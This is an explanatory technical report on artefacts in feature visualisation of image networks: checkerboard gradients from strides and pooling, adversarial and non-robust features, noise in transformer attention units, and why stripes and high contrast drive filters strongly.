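# Adversarial and texture-driven artefacts in feature visualisation of neural networks

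## What is a feature visualisation, and what counts as an artefact in one?

Feature visualisation is a method for studying neural networks that process images. A program starts from a picture of random noise and gradually alters its pixels to make one chosen part of the network respond more strongly. People then look at the picture and infer what that part detects, such as a curve, fur, a wheel or a dog's face. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method as activation maximisation, a name still in use. Researchers could already show what a network's first layer detects by drawing its weights as a picture, but they had no comparably general method for deeper layers.

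*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents activation maximisation as the counterpart of a neuroscience experiment from the 1950s. Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular angle. In activation maximisation, by contrast, a program can build from scratch an image that strongly activates a neuron.

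Many feature visualisations contain fine coloured noise, repeated stripes or harsh, high-contrast texture that rarely occurs in photographs. Some of this content is an artefact, meaning that it misrepresents what the network responds to when it processes real images, but some of it is accurate despite looking odd.

### How a network turns pixels into activations

A neural network receives a digital picture as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel, for red, green and blue. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), each layer contains a set of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, which are numbers set during training. The network slides the filter across the picture, multiplies the weights by the values beneath them at each position, and adds up the products. A large sum means that the spot matches the filter's pattern, for example an edge between dark and light. A simple step,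 often one that replaces negative sums with zero, then turns each sum into an activation. The activations of one filter at every position make up a channel, which maps where the pattern occurs.

The next layer applies filters to the stack of channels below it, and so responds to combinations of patterns. Pooling layers between the convolutional layers shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest activation in each small square. Some convolutional layers also shrink the maps, by moving the filter two or more positions at a time (the step size is called the stride). Activations deep in the network therefore depend on large regions of the picture. The last layer produces one score for each class. Much of the research described here uses networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

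Unlike CNNs, vision transformers divide an image into square patches, as described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). An image 224 pixels square, for example, gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and then updates these vectors layer by layer, passing information between patches. In the transformer that *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) mainly studied, each vector has 768 entries in most of the network and 3,072 in one part of each layer. A single entry, read across all the patches, corresponds roughly to a channel in a CNN.

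A "unit" here is whatever part of a network a researcher visualises. It may be a neuron (one channel at one position), a whole channel, a class output or a learned direction, which is a weighted combination of many activations found by a further training procedure.

### From noise to a finished image

The basic procedure has five steps.

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run the image through the network and read off the activation of the unit.
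3. Compute the gradient of that activation with respect to the pixels. For every pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the activation would change if the pixel's value rose slightly.
4. Change all the pixels by a small amount in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the activation no longer rises much or after a fixed number of rounds.

Training a network uses the same kind of calculation, but training adjusts the weights. Here the weights stay frozen and only the image changes. In symbols, the program looks for

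x* = argmax [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where x is an image, written as the list of its pixel values, and a(x) is the activation of the unit when the network processes x. R(x) is the regulariser, a number that grows as the image takes on some unwanted property, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily that number counts. "Argmax" means the image for which the quantity in brackets is largest, and x* is that image. With λ at zero, only the activation matters. Each round replaces the current image x with x + ε∇[a(x) − λR(x)], where ∇ stands for the gradient and ε (epsilon) for the step size.

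Even in simple cases the image needs some limit, because otherwise the program can often raise the activation just by making the pixels more extreme. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step so that its overall magnitude matched the dataset average. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the sum of the squared pixel values as the penalty R(x). *SALVE* (2025) adds a second penalty, total variation, which measures differences between neighbouring pixels and is therefore larger for speckled images than for smooth ones.

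The input to a first-layer unit is a weighted sum of pixels, so we know in advance that the best image of a given magnitude has the same pattern as the unit's filter. No such check exists for deeper units, and following the gradient uphill leads only to a local peak, an image that no small change can improve. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images per unit, on networks trained on handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) and on patches of natural images (12 by 12), and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the results were no longer this consistent. Current networks take far larger images, so it is safer to treat x* as one image that drives the unit strongly than as the image that drives it most.

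### What the program maximises

The objective, a(x), affects what the image looks like. A neuron objective uses the activation of one channel at one position. A channel objective uses the sum or mean of a channel's activation over all positions, so the program can raise it by repeating one pattern across the whole image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used channel objectives for most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, the article that set out the techniques most later work builds on. For transformers, Ghiasi and colleagues sum one vector entry over all patches, which is in effect a channel objective.

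A class objective uses the score for one class, such as "bell pepper". Networks normally convert these scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Simonyan and colleagues advise maximising the raw score instead of the probability, because the program can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of all the others. Olah and colleagues also got better images from raw scores, though they note that this may only be because it is harder to optimise through softmax.

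The method can also visualise learned directions. *Probing the Probes* (2025) visualises directions that stand for concepts such as "car" or "horse". Its objective measures how closely the network's activations align with the direction, relative to their total size, so scaling up all the activations does not raise the score. *SALVE* visualises sparse autoencoder features, which are directions found by training a second network to reconstruct the first network's activations from only a few active components. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the method to diffusion models, which generate images.

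Apart from the class probability, none of these objectives requires the unit to respond more than its neighbours do. For example, Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimised for the "hartebeest" class, an African antelope, is likely to activate the "impala" output strongly too. A visualisation can therefore show what drives a unit without showing what is specific to it.

### Why not just look at photographs?

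Instead of optimising an image, researchers can run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. These are called the top dataset examples, and researchers often show around nine per unit. They are especially useful for studying artefacts because a real photograph cannot contain patterns created by optimisation.

The photographs that most activate a unit can be ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone does not show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. The collection may also lack images that would settle this, and the top nine may all show only one of several things the unit responds to. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that marking the most active patch in each photograph made features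 considerably easier to interpret. This helps distinguish the bird from the branch, but not a feather's colour from its texture, because both are in the same patch.

Synthesis can separate such properties. The program adds only what its objective favours, so an image for a branch-detecting unit need not contain a bird. Olah and colleagues' main argument for optimisation is that it separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. This argument holds only to the extent that the image is free of artefacts, and many researchers now use both synthesised images and real photographs as evidence. Ghiasi and colleagues, for example, pair every visualisation with the ImageNet photographs that most activate the same unit.

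### Frequency, contrast, texture and adversarial patterns

A photograph of a panda sitting in front of a pale wall is enough to introduce the terms used to describe these images.

Spatial frequency describes how rapidly brightness or colour alternates across an image. Light that fades slowly across a wall has low frequency, while the hairs of an animal's coat, which alternate between light and dark every pixel or two, have high frequency. Most of the content of natural photographs lies at low frequencies. Contrast is the size of the difference in brightness or colour. A black ear against a white head has high contrast, and a faint stain on a wall has low contrast.

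The fur is a texture because one small piece of it looks much like another, so a description of a typical piece also describes the whole. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define texture in a similar way, as an image region with spatially stationary statistics. The panda as a whole is not a texture, because a piece of its ear looks nothing like a piece of its paw. Objects can also form a texture when they are repeated, as in the paper's example of many bottles side by side.

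In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a pattern too faint for people to notice to the panda photograph, and the network GoogLeNet classified the result as a gibbon. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model err. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the definition requires a mistake but does not require the change to be invisible to people.

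Goodfellow and colleagues computed their pattern from a gradient with respect to the pixels, and feature visualisation uses the same kind of gradient. The two procedures differ mainly in where they start. Nguyen and colleagues explain that activation maximisation easily produces an adversarial example when it starts from a photograph. When it starts from noise without a regulariser, it often produces an unrecognisable image. They show one that a network classifies as a bell pepper but in which people see only high-frequency noise. In this report, an adversarial pattern is any input that drives a network strongly although people do not see in it what the response implies.

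### Three origins of a strange pattern

Noise, stripes and texture in a visualisation can come about in three ways, which are hard to tell apart by eye.

Some patterns come from the optimiser. The gradient has its own structure, including a checkerboard introduced by pooling and strided convolutions, and this structure builds up in the image over hundreds of steps. Olah and colleagues compared step directions for the same objective, each the steepest under a different measure of distance between images, and found that some increased high frequencies while others reduced them. Because the unit was the same throughout, these differences cannot be information about it. Such patterns usually raise the activation somewhat, since each step follows the gradient, but they are artefacts of the optimiser because another route to an equally high activation would have left them out.

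Other patterns do drive the unit and persist across optimisers, but do not occur in photographs. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) compares such images to "neural illusions". Very high activations are a warning sign. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) reports that feature visualisations usually activate units substantially more than natural images do. An input that activates a unit more than the natural images it is compared with is called a superstimulus. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports one for a model that predicts human brain responses. For the fusiform face area, a brain region selective for faces, the model's predicted response to an optimised image is about four times as strong as its predicted response to a portrait photograph. The paper warns that this does not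 mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. The comparison uses a single portrait, so the factor of four is only a rough guide.

A superstimulus may exaggerate something that photographs contain, as the concept images in *Probing the Probes* appear to, so a strong response alone does not make it an artefact. It is misleading when the content that produces the response is absent from photographs, because that content cannot explain how the unit responds to them.

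The remaining possibility is that the unit uses the texture when the network processes photographs. Ghiasi and colleagues describe a transformer unit whose visualisation looks like gravel. The photograph that activates it most shows a lizard on a pebbly road, and the unit is active on almost all the rocky patches and inactive on those containing the lizard. The texture in the visualisation therefore correctly shows what the unit detects. Texture can also determine how a network classifies a whole image. When Geirhos and colleagues applied elephant skin texture to a picture of a cat, a standard CNN's top prediction was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%. Researchers disagree about how far this generalises. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape.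 Their finding concerns networks as a whole, and a network that relies mainly on shape can still contain individual units that respond to texture.

A pattern in a feature visualisation is an artefact only if it comes from the optimiser or is absent from photographs. A texture that the unit uses on photographs is not an artefact, though readers can easily mistake it for an object. One image from Olah and colleagues, made for a unit in the middle of GoogLeNet, seems to show the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. When they generated several images for the same unit and required them to differ, some had no eyes and showed mostly fur. The dataset examples that activated the unit most were broadly consistent with this, and one was a spoon with a colour and texture close to those of dog fur.

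## Why do unconstrained visualisations fill with fine noise?

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues report that optimising an image without a regulariser fills it with noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns to which the network responds strongly. Carefully tuning the step size did not remove the noise. After a long optimisation, some of what the unit really detects tended to appear too, but the noise still dominated.

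Olah and colleagues thought these patterns were closely related to adversarial examples, but wrote that they did not fully understand why the patterns form. They mainly suspected strided convolutions and pooling, which convolutional networks use to shrink their feature maps. Later research supports that suspicion but also points to causes unrelated to shrinking.

### How a stride leaves a grid in the gradient

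If a filter's width is not divisible by its stride (the number of pixels it moves at a time), the filter covers some pixels more often than their neighbours. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) calls this uneven overlap.

A single row of pixels is enough to show the effect. Take pixels x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on, and a filter three pixels wide with weights w₀, w₁ and w₂. With a stride of 2, output number j is

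y(j) = w₀·x(2j) + w₁·x(2j+1) + w₂·x(2j+2)

Suppose the program maximises the sum of all the outputs, as with a channel objective. The gradient at each output is then 1, and each pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights that multiply it. Pixel x(2) is the last pixel under the first filter position and the first under the second, so its gradient is w₀ + w₂. Pixel x(3) is under the second position only, so its gradient is w₁. If all the weights are 1, the gradients away from the edges alternate between 2 and 1. A filter four pixels wide would cover each of these pixels exactly twice, so their gradients would all be 2.

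In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical patterns multiply. With a 3 by 3 filter, pixels receive 4, 2 or 1 contributions in a checkerboard-like grid, so some receive four times as many as their diagonal neighbours. The grid stays in the same place at every step, so each step reinforces it.

Odena and colleagues mainly studied networks that generate images. These networks enlarge small maps with transposed convolution, in which each point of the small map adds a weighted square to the larger one. The grid appeared in their output before any training, and it vanished when the researchers replaced transposed convolution with plain resizing followed by an ordinary convolution. The finding applies to feature visualisation because computing the gradient through a strided convolution is itself a transposed convolution. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in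 CNNs* (2020) makes the same point about ordinary image classifiers, and adds that the grid affects the weights they learn, since training uses these gradients too.

Choosing a filter width divisible by the stride does not solve the problem, because trained filters have unequal weights. With a width of 4 and a stride of 2, alternate pixels receive w₀ + w₂ and w₁ + w₃, which are equal only if training happens to balance them. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with no overlap, in which a 2 by 2 filter with a stride of 2 covers each pixel once and has weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. In every 2 by 2 block of the image, the gradient is +1 at three pixels and −1 at the fourth.

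In the extreme case, a single-pixel filter with a stride of 2 skips three quarters of its input. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that the widely used CNNs ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 contain such layers. The skipped positions receive no gradient through these layers, which adds noise when a program reconstructs a network's input by gradient descent.

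### Max pooling and depth

Max pooling produces a less regular pattern because only the largest activation in each window affects the output. If a window holds 0.3, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the position with 0.9 gets the whole gradient and the other three get none. Average pooling would give each of the four a quarter. The position of the largest activation varies from window to window and can move as the image changes, so the gradient becomes a scatter of isolated points. Odena and colleagues suspected that max pooling caused the disorganised noise they saw alongside the checkerboard.

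*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the gradient lies at high frequencies in each layer of a ResNet-50. The share jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend, so the jumps do not depend on training. Replacing max pooling with average pooling clearly changed the measurements.

Odena and colleagues note that the patterns of successive layers could cancel out but often compound. If the row of pixels has a second layer of the same kind (width 3, stride 2, all weights 1) on top of the first, the first layer's outputs receive gradients of 2, 1, 2, 1 instead of 1 each, and the pixels receive 3, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3, 1. The gradient still varies from one pixel to the next, and the pattern now repeats every four pixels. In two dimensions, the largest gradient is nine times the smallest.

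Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, hypothesise that noise also arises at the step that replaces negative sums with zero, because irrelevant features with positive sums pass through it. Like Muzellec and Herdt, they study saliency maps, which use the gradient to mark the pixels that matter for a network's decision about a given photograph. Feature visualisation uses the same gradients but adds up hundreds of them.

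The gradients behind these patterns are correct, and the network really is more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours. But experiments by Herdt and colleagues suggest that this unevenness has little to do with what the network recognises. They replaced every strided convolution except the first with a trained substitute that shrinks the feature map smoothly. The gradient maps became less noisy, while a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%. The modified networks did worse on one test, which deletes the pixels marked as important in a gradient map and checks how quickly the prediction collapses. Herdt and colleagues think this is because the original networks rely on fewer pixels. Odena and colleagues had already wondered whether such sensitive pixels make adversarial examples easier to produce, but they did not investigate it.

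### What counts as the steepest step

The amount of this noise also depends on which of several measures of distance the program uses, where distance means how much a step changes the image. Each step should raise the activation as much as possible for a given distance.

Let g be the gradient of the activation and Δ the change to the image, both with one entry per pixel value. For a small step, the activation rises by approximately the sum of the products of their entries. If the step is limited by Euclidean distance (L2), the square root of the summed squared changes, the Δ that raises the activation most is proportional to g. L-infinity counts only the largest change to any single pixel value. Under that limit, the best Δ changes every value by the full amount allowed, regardless of the size of g, upwards where g is positive and downwards where it is negative.

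Suppose that g is 10 on a dog's ear and alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 across the background. An L2 step changes the background a hundred times less than the ear. An L-infinity step changes both equally, so the background fills with alternating noise at full strength. Goodfellow and colleagues used an L-infinity step to make the pattern they added to the panda photograph. Such a step does not strengthen every pattern. It would flatten the 2, 1, 2, 1 grid because the grid's values are all positive. But when Olah and colleagues compared the L2 and L-infinity directions on a trained network, the L-infinity direction had more high-frequency content.

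The third direction in the comparison comes from decorrelated coordinates, which account for neighbouring pixels in photographs usually having similar values. The program can describe the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and measure each wave relative to its typical strength in photographs, s. A step of ordinary gradient ascent in these coordinates changes each wave in the image by an amount proportional to s² times its gradient. If low-frequency waves are typically ten times as strong as high-frequency ones, and the gradient is equal for both, the low-frequency waves change a hundred times as much. High frequencies can still build up if successive gradients keep strengthening them, but they do so slowly, so this change of coordinates also serves as a remedy for the noise.

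The choice of direction matters more because the program usually stops before it reaches the best possible image. Olah and colleagues found that the activation kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially. A visualisation therefore usually reflects the route taken up to the point where the program stopped.

### Fragile patterns that help a network classify

The gradient's structure and the optimiser are one explanation for the noise. A second is that the network has learned to use faint patterns in photographs that people do not notice, and that the visualisation program finds and amplifies these patterns.

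Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this idea precise for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so its value helps predict the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst small change allowed to every image. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary photographs, but small changes to the image can make it indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards only correct predictions, so it encourages a network to use both kinds.

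To test whether real datasets contain such features, the researchers chose a new class for each training photograph, altered the photograph very slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it with the new class. To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The researchers trained new networks on this set and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. They did this for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and for Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird".

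| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row gives the strongest evidence. A fixed rule might label every dog "cat", so a network that learned the visible shapes would call real dogs cats and score badly. The networks scored far better than that, so they must have learned patterns from the faint alterations that also hold for real photographs.

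If the same is true of feature visualisations, some of the noise is not an artefact, because it shows something that the unit does use on photographs. Ilyas and colleagues take this view, and argue that methods which force explanations to look natural hide features that are meaningful to the network. Their experiment does not fully support it, because they tested how small changes to photographs affect the class that a whole network assigns. A visualisation grows from noise over hundreds of steps and can contain a pattern at a strength that no photograph has. They also accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a network could not learn to classify real photographs. A pattern that drives a unit strongly is therefore not necessarily useful on photographs.

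Researchers also disagree about how meaningful these patterns are to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which questions the account, describes non-robust features as always noise-like and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them are entangled with features people recognise, and are easier to interpret than adversarial noise suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give each adversarial image. For most of the images, they chose correctly at rates well above chance. Noise in a visualisation may therefore be a distorted view of something familiar, such as the finest hairs in a patch of fur.

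### Visualising networks trained to resist adversarial examples

If fragile features contribute to the noise, a network that does not use them should give cleaner visualisations. Adversarial training produces such networks. Each training step searches for the small change to each image that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images. Features that small changes can reverse are of little use during this training.

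In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. They visualised units in the layer just before the class scores, with no regulariser, starting from noise or photographs. For the standard network, the activation rose easily, but the images looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting image. For the adversarially trained network, the images contained recognisable content, such as stripes or red limbs. A given unit produced the same content from different starting images, and that content also appeared in the test photographs that most activated the unit.

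An experiment by Engstrom and colleagues suggests why. They altered one photograph until its activations in this layer nearly matched those of a different photograph. With a standard network, the altered photograph still looked almost unchanged, but an adversarially trained network required far larger alterations to get close to a match. Barely visible changes can therefore produce very different activations in a standard network, and an unconstrained optimiser can use such changes to reach a high activation.

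Strides and pooling alone do not easily explain this result, because both networks had the same architecture. Training must matter as well. The clean images do not necessarily show what the standard network's units detect, since adversarial training produces a different network with different features. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Herdt and colleagues tested classified 57.89% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 76.15% for the standard one.

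### Do robust networks simply ignore high frequencies?

Robust networks may give cleaner images because they rely on low frequencies and ignore fine detail. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the link between robustness and frequency in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks*, although they made no feature visualisations. They studied ResNet-18 networks trained both to classify photographs and to match recordings of human brain activity. Matching the activity of later visual areas made the networks more robust to adversarial attacks.

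To estimate which frequencies each network relied on, the researchers made adversarial changes to photographs and measured the frequencies of those changes in cycles per image, the number of light-dark alternations that fit across the picture. More robust networks relied more on frequencies below 3.5 cycles (a rank correlation of 0.87) and on a middle band from 28 to 56 cycles (0.98), and less on the highest band, from 56 to 112 cycles (−0.81). They also relied less on the band from 7 to 14 cycles (−0.67), so the correlation did not change steadily from low to high frequencies.

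Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to rely on particular bands by scrambling the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. Networks trained to rely on the middle band became less robust, despite the near-perfect correlation. Training networks to rely on low frequencies helped a little at most, even though it shifted their frequency use much further than brain matching had. They conclude that the shift in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations and not the main cause of robustness. These were small networks with 50 classes, and adversarial training may work differently from brain matching. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that Engstrom's images are clean just because the networks ignore high frequencies.

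### Noise without strided convolutions or pooling

Vision transformers are another test, because the standard design has no pooling and no stack of strided convolutions. It shrinks the image only once, at the start, when it turns each patch into a vector. Ghiasi and colleagues still found strong high-frequency noise in the visualisations of some of its parts.

The noise appeared in attention, the part that passes information between patches. Attention computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each patch. The match between one patch's query and another patch's key sets how much of the other patch's value the first one takes in. Visualisations of single entries in these vectors consisted mostly of high-frequency patterns, and those from early layers looked no different from those from deep layers. Entries in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes every patch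 separately, gave readable images. The attention images were noisy even though Ghiasi and colleagues used several regularisers, including a total variation penalty and random shifts of the image.

Ghiasi and colleagues hypothesise that queries, keys and values are crowded, since each has only a quarter as many entries as the feed-forward part. If the network represents more concepts than a vector has entries, each entry has to take part in several concepts, and an image that maximises that entry mixes them. They also report that the inputs to attention gave roughly meaningful images in early layers, where there are fewer features to store, but failed to in deeper ones. This fits the hypothesis but does not establish it, because width is not the only difference between these vectors and the feed-forward part. Rotating all the queries and keys together would leave every match between them unchanged,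 so a single entry of a query or key need not represent anything. The feed-forward entries cannot be freely rotated in this way, because Ghiasi and colleagues read them after a function that acts on each entry separately.

Shrinking the image cannot explain why some units give noise while others in the same network give readable images. The step that turns patches into vectors can leave a pattern in the gradient that repeats with every patch, much as in Herdt's example of a filter without overlap. But the gradient for a feed-forward entry passes back through the same step, and the images for that entry are readable. An explanation based on convolution alone therefore covers the checkerboards in CNNs, but not this difference between units.

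The noise does not mean that these transformers depend on fine detail. When Ghiasi and colleagues removed the high frequencies from ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of ResNets fell sharply, but the accuracy of the transformers fell much less.

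## Why do repeated stripes and strong contrast activate units so strongly?

Bold stripes and strong contrast have a partly different explanation from fine noise, and it begins with simple arithmetic on a single filter.

### The best input for one filter

Take a filter with weights w₁ to wₙ, and write each pixel as its difference from mid-grey, so that lighter pixels are positive and darker ones negative. The filter's response is

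r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose no pixel may differ from grey by more than c, as in an L-infinity step. Each pixel appears in only one product, so the input that maximises the response sets every pixel to its limit, with the sign of its weight. This input is c·sign(w), where sign(w) replaces every positive weight with +1 and every negative weight with −1. The response is c times the sum of the absolute weights.

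For w = (1, −1, 1, −1), the input that produces the largest response is (c, −c, c, −c), a full-contrast grating (regular light and dark stripes), and the response is 4c. A single bright pixel of value c on a grey background gives at most c. An evenly bright area gives 0 because the positive and negative weights cancel.

The response is proportional to the contrast, c. Hard edges also increase the response when each pixel is limited separately. For example, the filter (0.2, −1, 2, −1, 0.2) has weights that fade towards its ends. An input with the same soft pattern and a brightest pixel of c gives a response of 3.04c, while full-contrast stripes give 4.4c. If the limit applies instead to the overall magnitude of the image, the soft pattern gives the largest response.

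If a filter has n weights with an average size of m, and no pixel changes by more than c, the best pattern gives a response of c·m·n. For a fixed c and m, this response grows with the number of weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used this formula to explain adversarial examples. For example, a 7×7 filter that reads three colours has 147 weights. If every weight is +1 or −1, the best pattern gives 147c. Random noise of the same strength typically gives only about 12c (the square root of 147, times c), in either direction, because most of the products of pixel changes and weights cancel.

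The formula is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on one that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. They shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range, in the direction given by the signs of the weights, and the error rate rose to 99%. The pattern they added looked unrelated to 3s and 7s to people.

The formula produces stripes only if the filter's weights alternate between positive and negative in strips, as they do in many trained filters. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019) point out in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* that CNNs trained on photographs learn filters that look like colour blobs and Gabor kernels. A Gabor kernel is a small set of parallel stripes that fades out towards its edges. For such a filter, sign(w) is a set of hard-edged stripes with the same orientation.

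### Normalisation and deeper layers

Many networks normalise their activations, and some kinds of normalisation remove the benefit of extra contrast. Suppose a network divides the filter's response by the magnitude of the input (the square root of the summed squares). The grating (c, −c, c, −c) has a magnitude of 2c, so its normalised response is 2, whatever the value of c. A single bright pixel gives 1. The grating is still the best pattern, but its response is now only twice that of the single pixel, instead of four times. Layer normalisation, which is standard in transformers, has a similar effect because it divides each patch's vector by the spread of its own entries. Batch normalisation, which is common in CNNs, does not have this effect because after training it only multiplies and shifts activations by fixed amounts.

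The argument is weaker still for deeper layers. A deep unit may have negative weights on the channels that detect stripes, in which case stripes lower its activation. The formula also assumes that the response is linear in the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that modern networks come close to this, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. However, networks of the usual kind divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear only within each region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly and found evidence against it. Photographs and their adversarial versions lay in different regions, and the network was much less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one.

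A single step in the direction of the gradient's signs may therefore end far from the input that most activates a deep unit. Feature visualisation depends less on linearity because it recomputes the gradient after every small step, but no simple formula predicts the final image.

### Stripes in a stack of convolutions

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, extended the linear argument from one filter to a stack of layers. A convolution turns a wave, meaning a grating with smooth stripes, into a wave of the same frequency and orientation, changing only its strength and position. A second convolution does the same, so each wave passes through the stack separately from the others. Among inputs of the same overall magnitude, the one that changes the output most is therefore the single wave that the stack amplifies most.

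The proof covers convolutions with a stride of 1, filters that wrap around the edges of the image, and no nonlinear steps such as max pooling. With a larger stride, the most effective input is a combination of a few waves. The result concerns the combined activations of a whole layer, so it does not identify the best input for any one unit.

To see whether real networks behave this way, Tsuzuku and Sato added a single wave to ImageNet photographs and counted how often the network's prediction changed. They used the same wave for every photograph and every network. They also tried a hard-edged version, made by taking the sign of the wave. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed when the pattern altered pixel values by up to 10 or 20 on a scale from 0 to 255.

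| Pattern added | Limit | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Smooth wave | 10 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| Hard-edged wave | 10 | 44.1 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 39.5 |
| Random noise | 20 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| Smooth wave | 20 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 |
| Hard-edged wave | 20 | 74.1 | 66.9 | 79.0 | 62.5 |

Stripes changed about three to five times as many predictions as random noise of the same strength. Hard edges helped in all four networks at the lower limit, as the sign(w) formula suggests, but in only two at the higher limit.

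The networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies and fairly robust to the highest ones, so this experiment helps explain broad, visible stripes more than pixel-level noise. Tsuzuku and Sato also tested multilayer perceptrons, which have no sliding filters, on smaller datasets. In most cases these did not have the weakness, which suggests that convolution contributes to it.

Co and colleagues obtained similar results with stripes not tuned to any network. They generated 1,000 patterns of Gabor noise, each with stripes of random thickness and orientation, and added them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The patterns altered pixel values by at most 12 levels out of 256. The median pattern changed 55.5% of VGG-19's predictions, against 21.0% for random noise. The figures were 46.8% and 25.8% for ResNet-50, and 34.9% and 13.2% for Inception v3. The orientation of the stripes made almost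 no difference. Co and colleagues suspect that Gabor noise exploits the Gabor-like filters. A network with such filters at many orientations would be sensitive to stripes at any angle.

Both experiments measured changed predictions rather than unit activations. Stripes could change a prediction by disrupting the units that detect the object, without strongly activating any unit. The results show that stripes disturb CNNs far more than random noise does, but they don't show that a particular unit responds more to stripes than to photographs.

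### Gratings shown to newer networks

In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 45 of the large image encoders that many current systems use. They showed each encoder Gabor patches (small gratings that fade out at the edges) and noise restricted to a narrow band of frequencies, then measured the angle between its output for the pattern and its output for a plain field of the same average brightness.

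The responses varied irregularly with frequency. DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled photographs, and the encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion were most sensitive to a middle band. OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned images, and SAM-2, which outlines objects, were very inconsistent. Many of the encoders were less sensitive to low frequencies. Finer stripes therefore do not always produce a stronger response. The angle measures how far a pattern changes the direction of an encoder's whole output, so an individual unit could still behave differently.

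*IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) tested individual units in vision transformers, including DINOv2, DINOv3 and OpenCLIP, with gratings at 36 orientations and five frequencies. It counted a unit as selective if its response depended on orientation more than chance would explain. Most selective units were in early and middle layers. Their responses typically fell to half the peak when the grating turned 15 to 40 degrees away from the best angle, which is similar to neurons in the primary visual cortex. Selectivity faded in deeper layers, except in MAE, a model that learns by filling in hidden patches.

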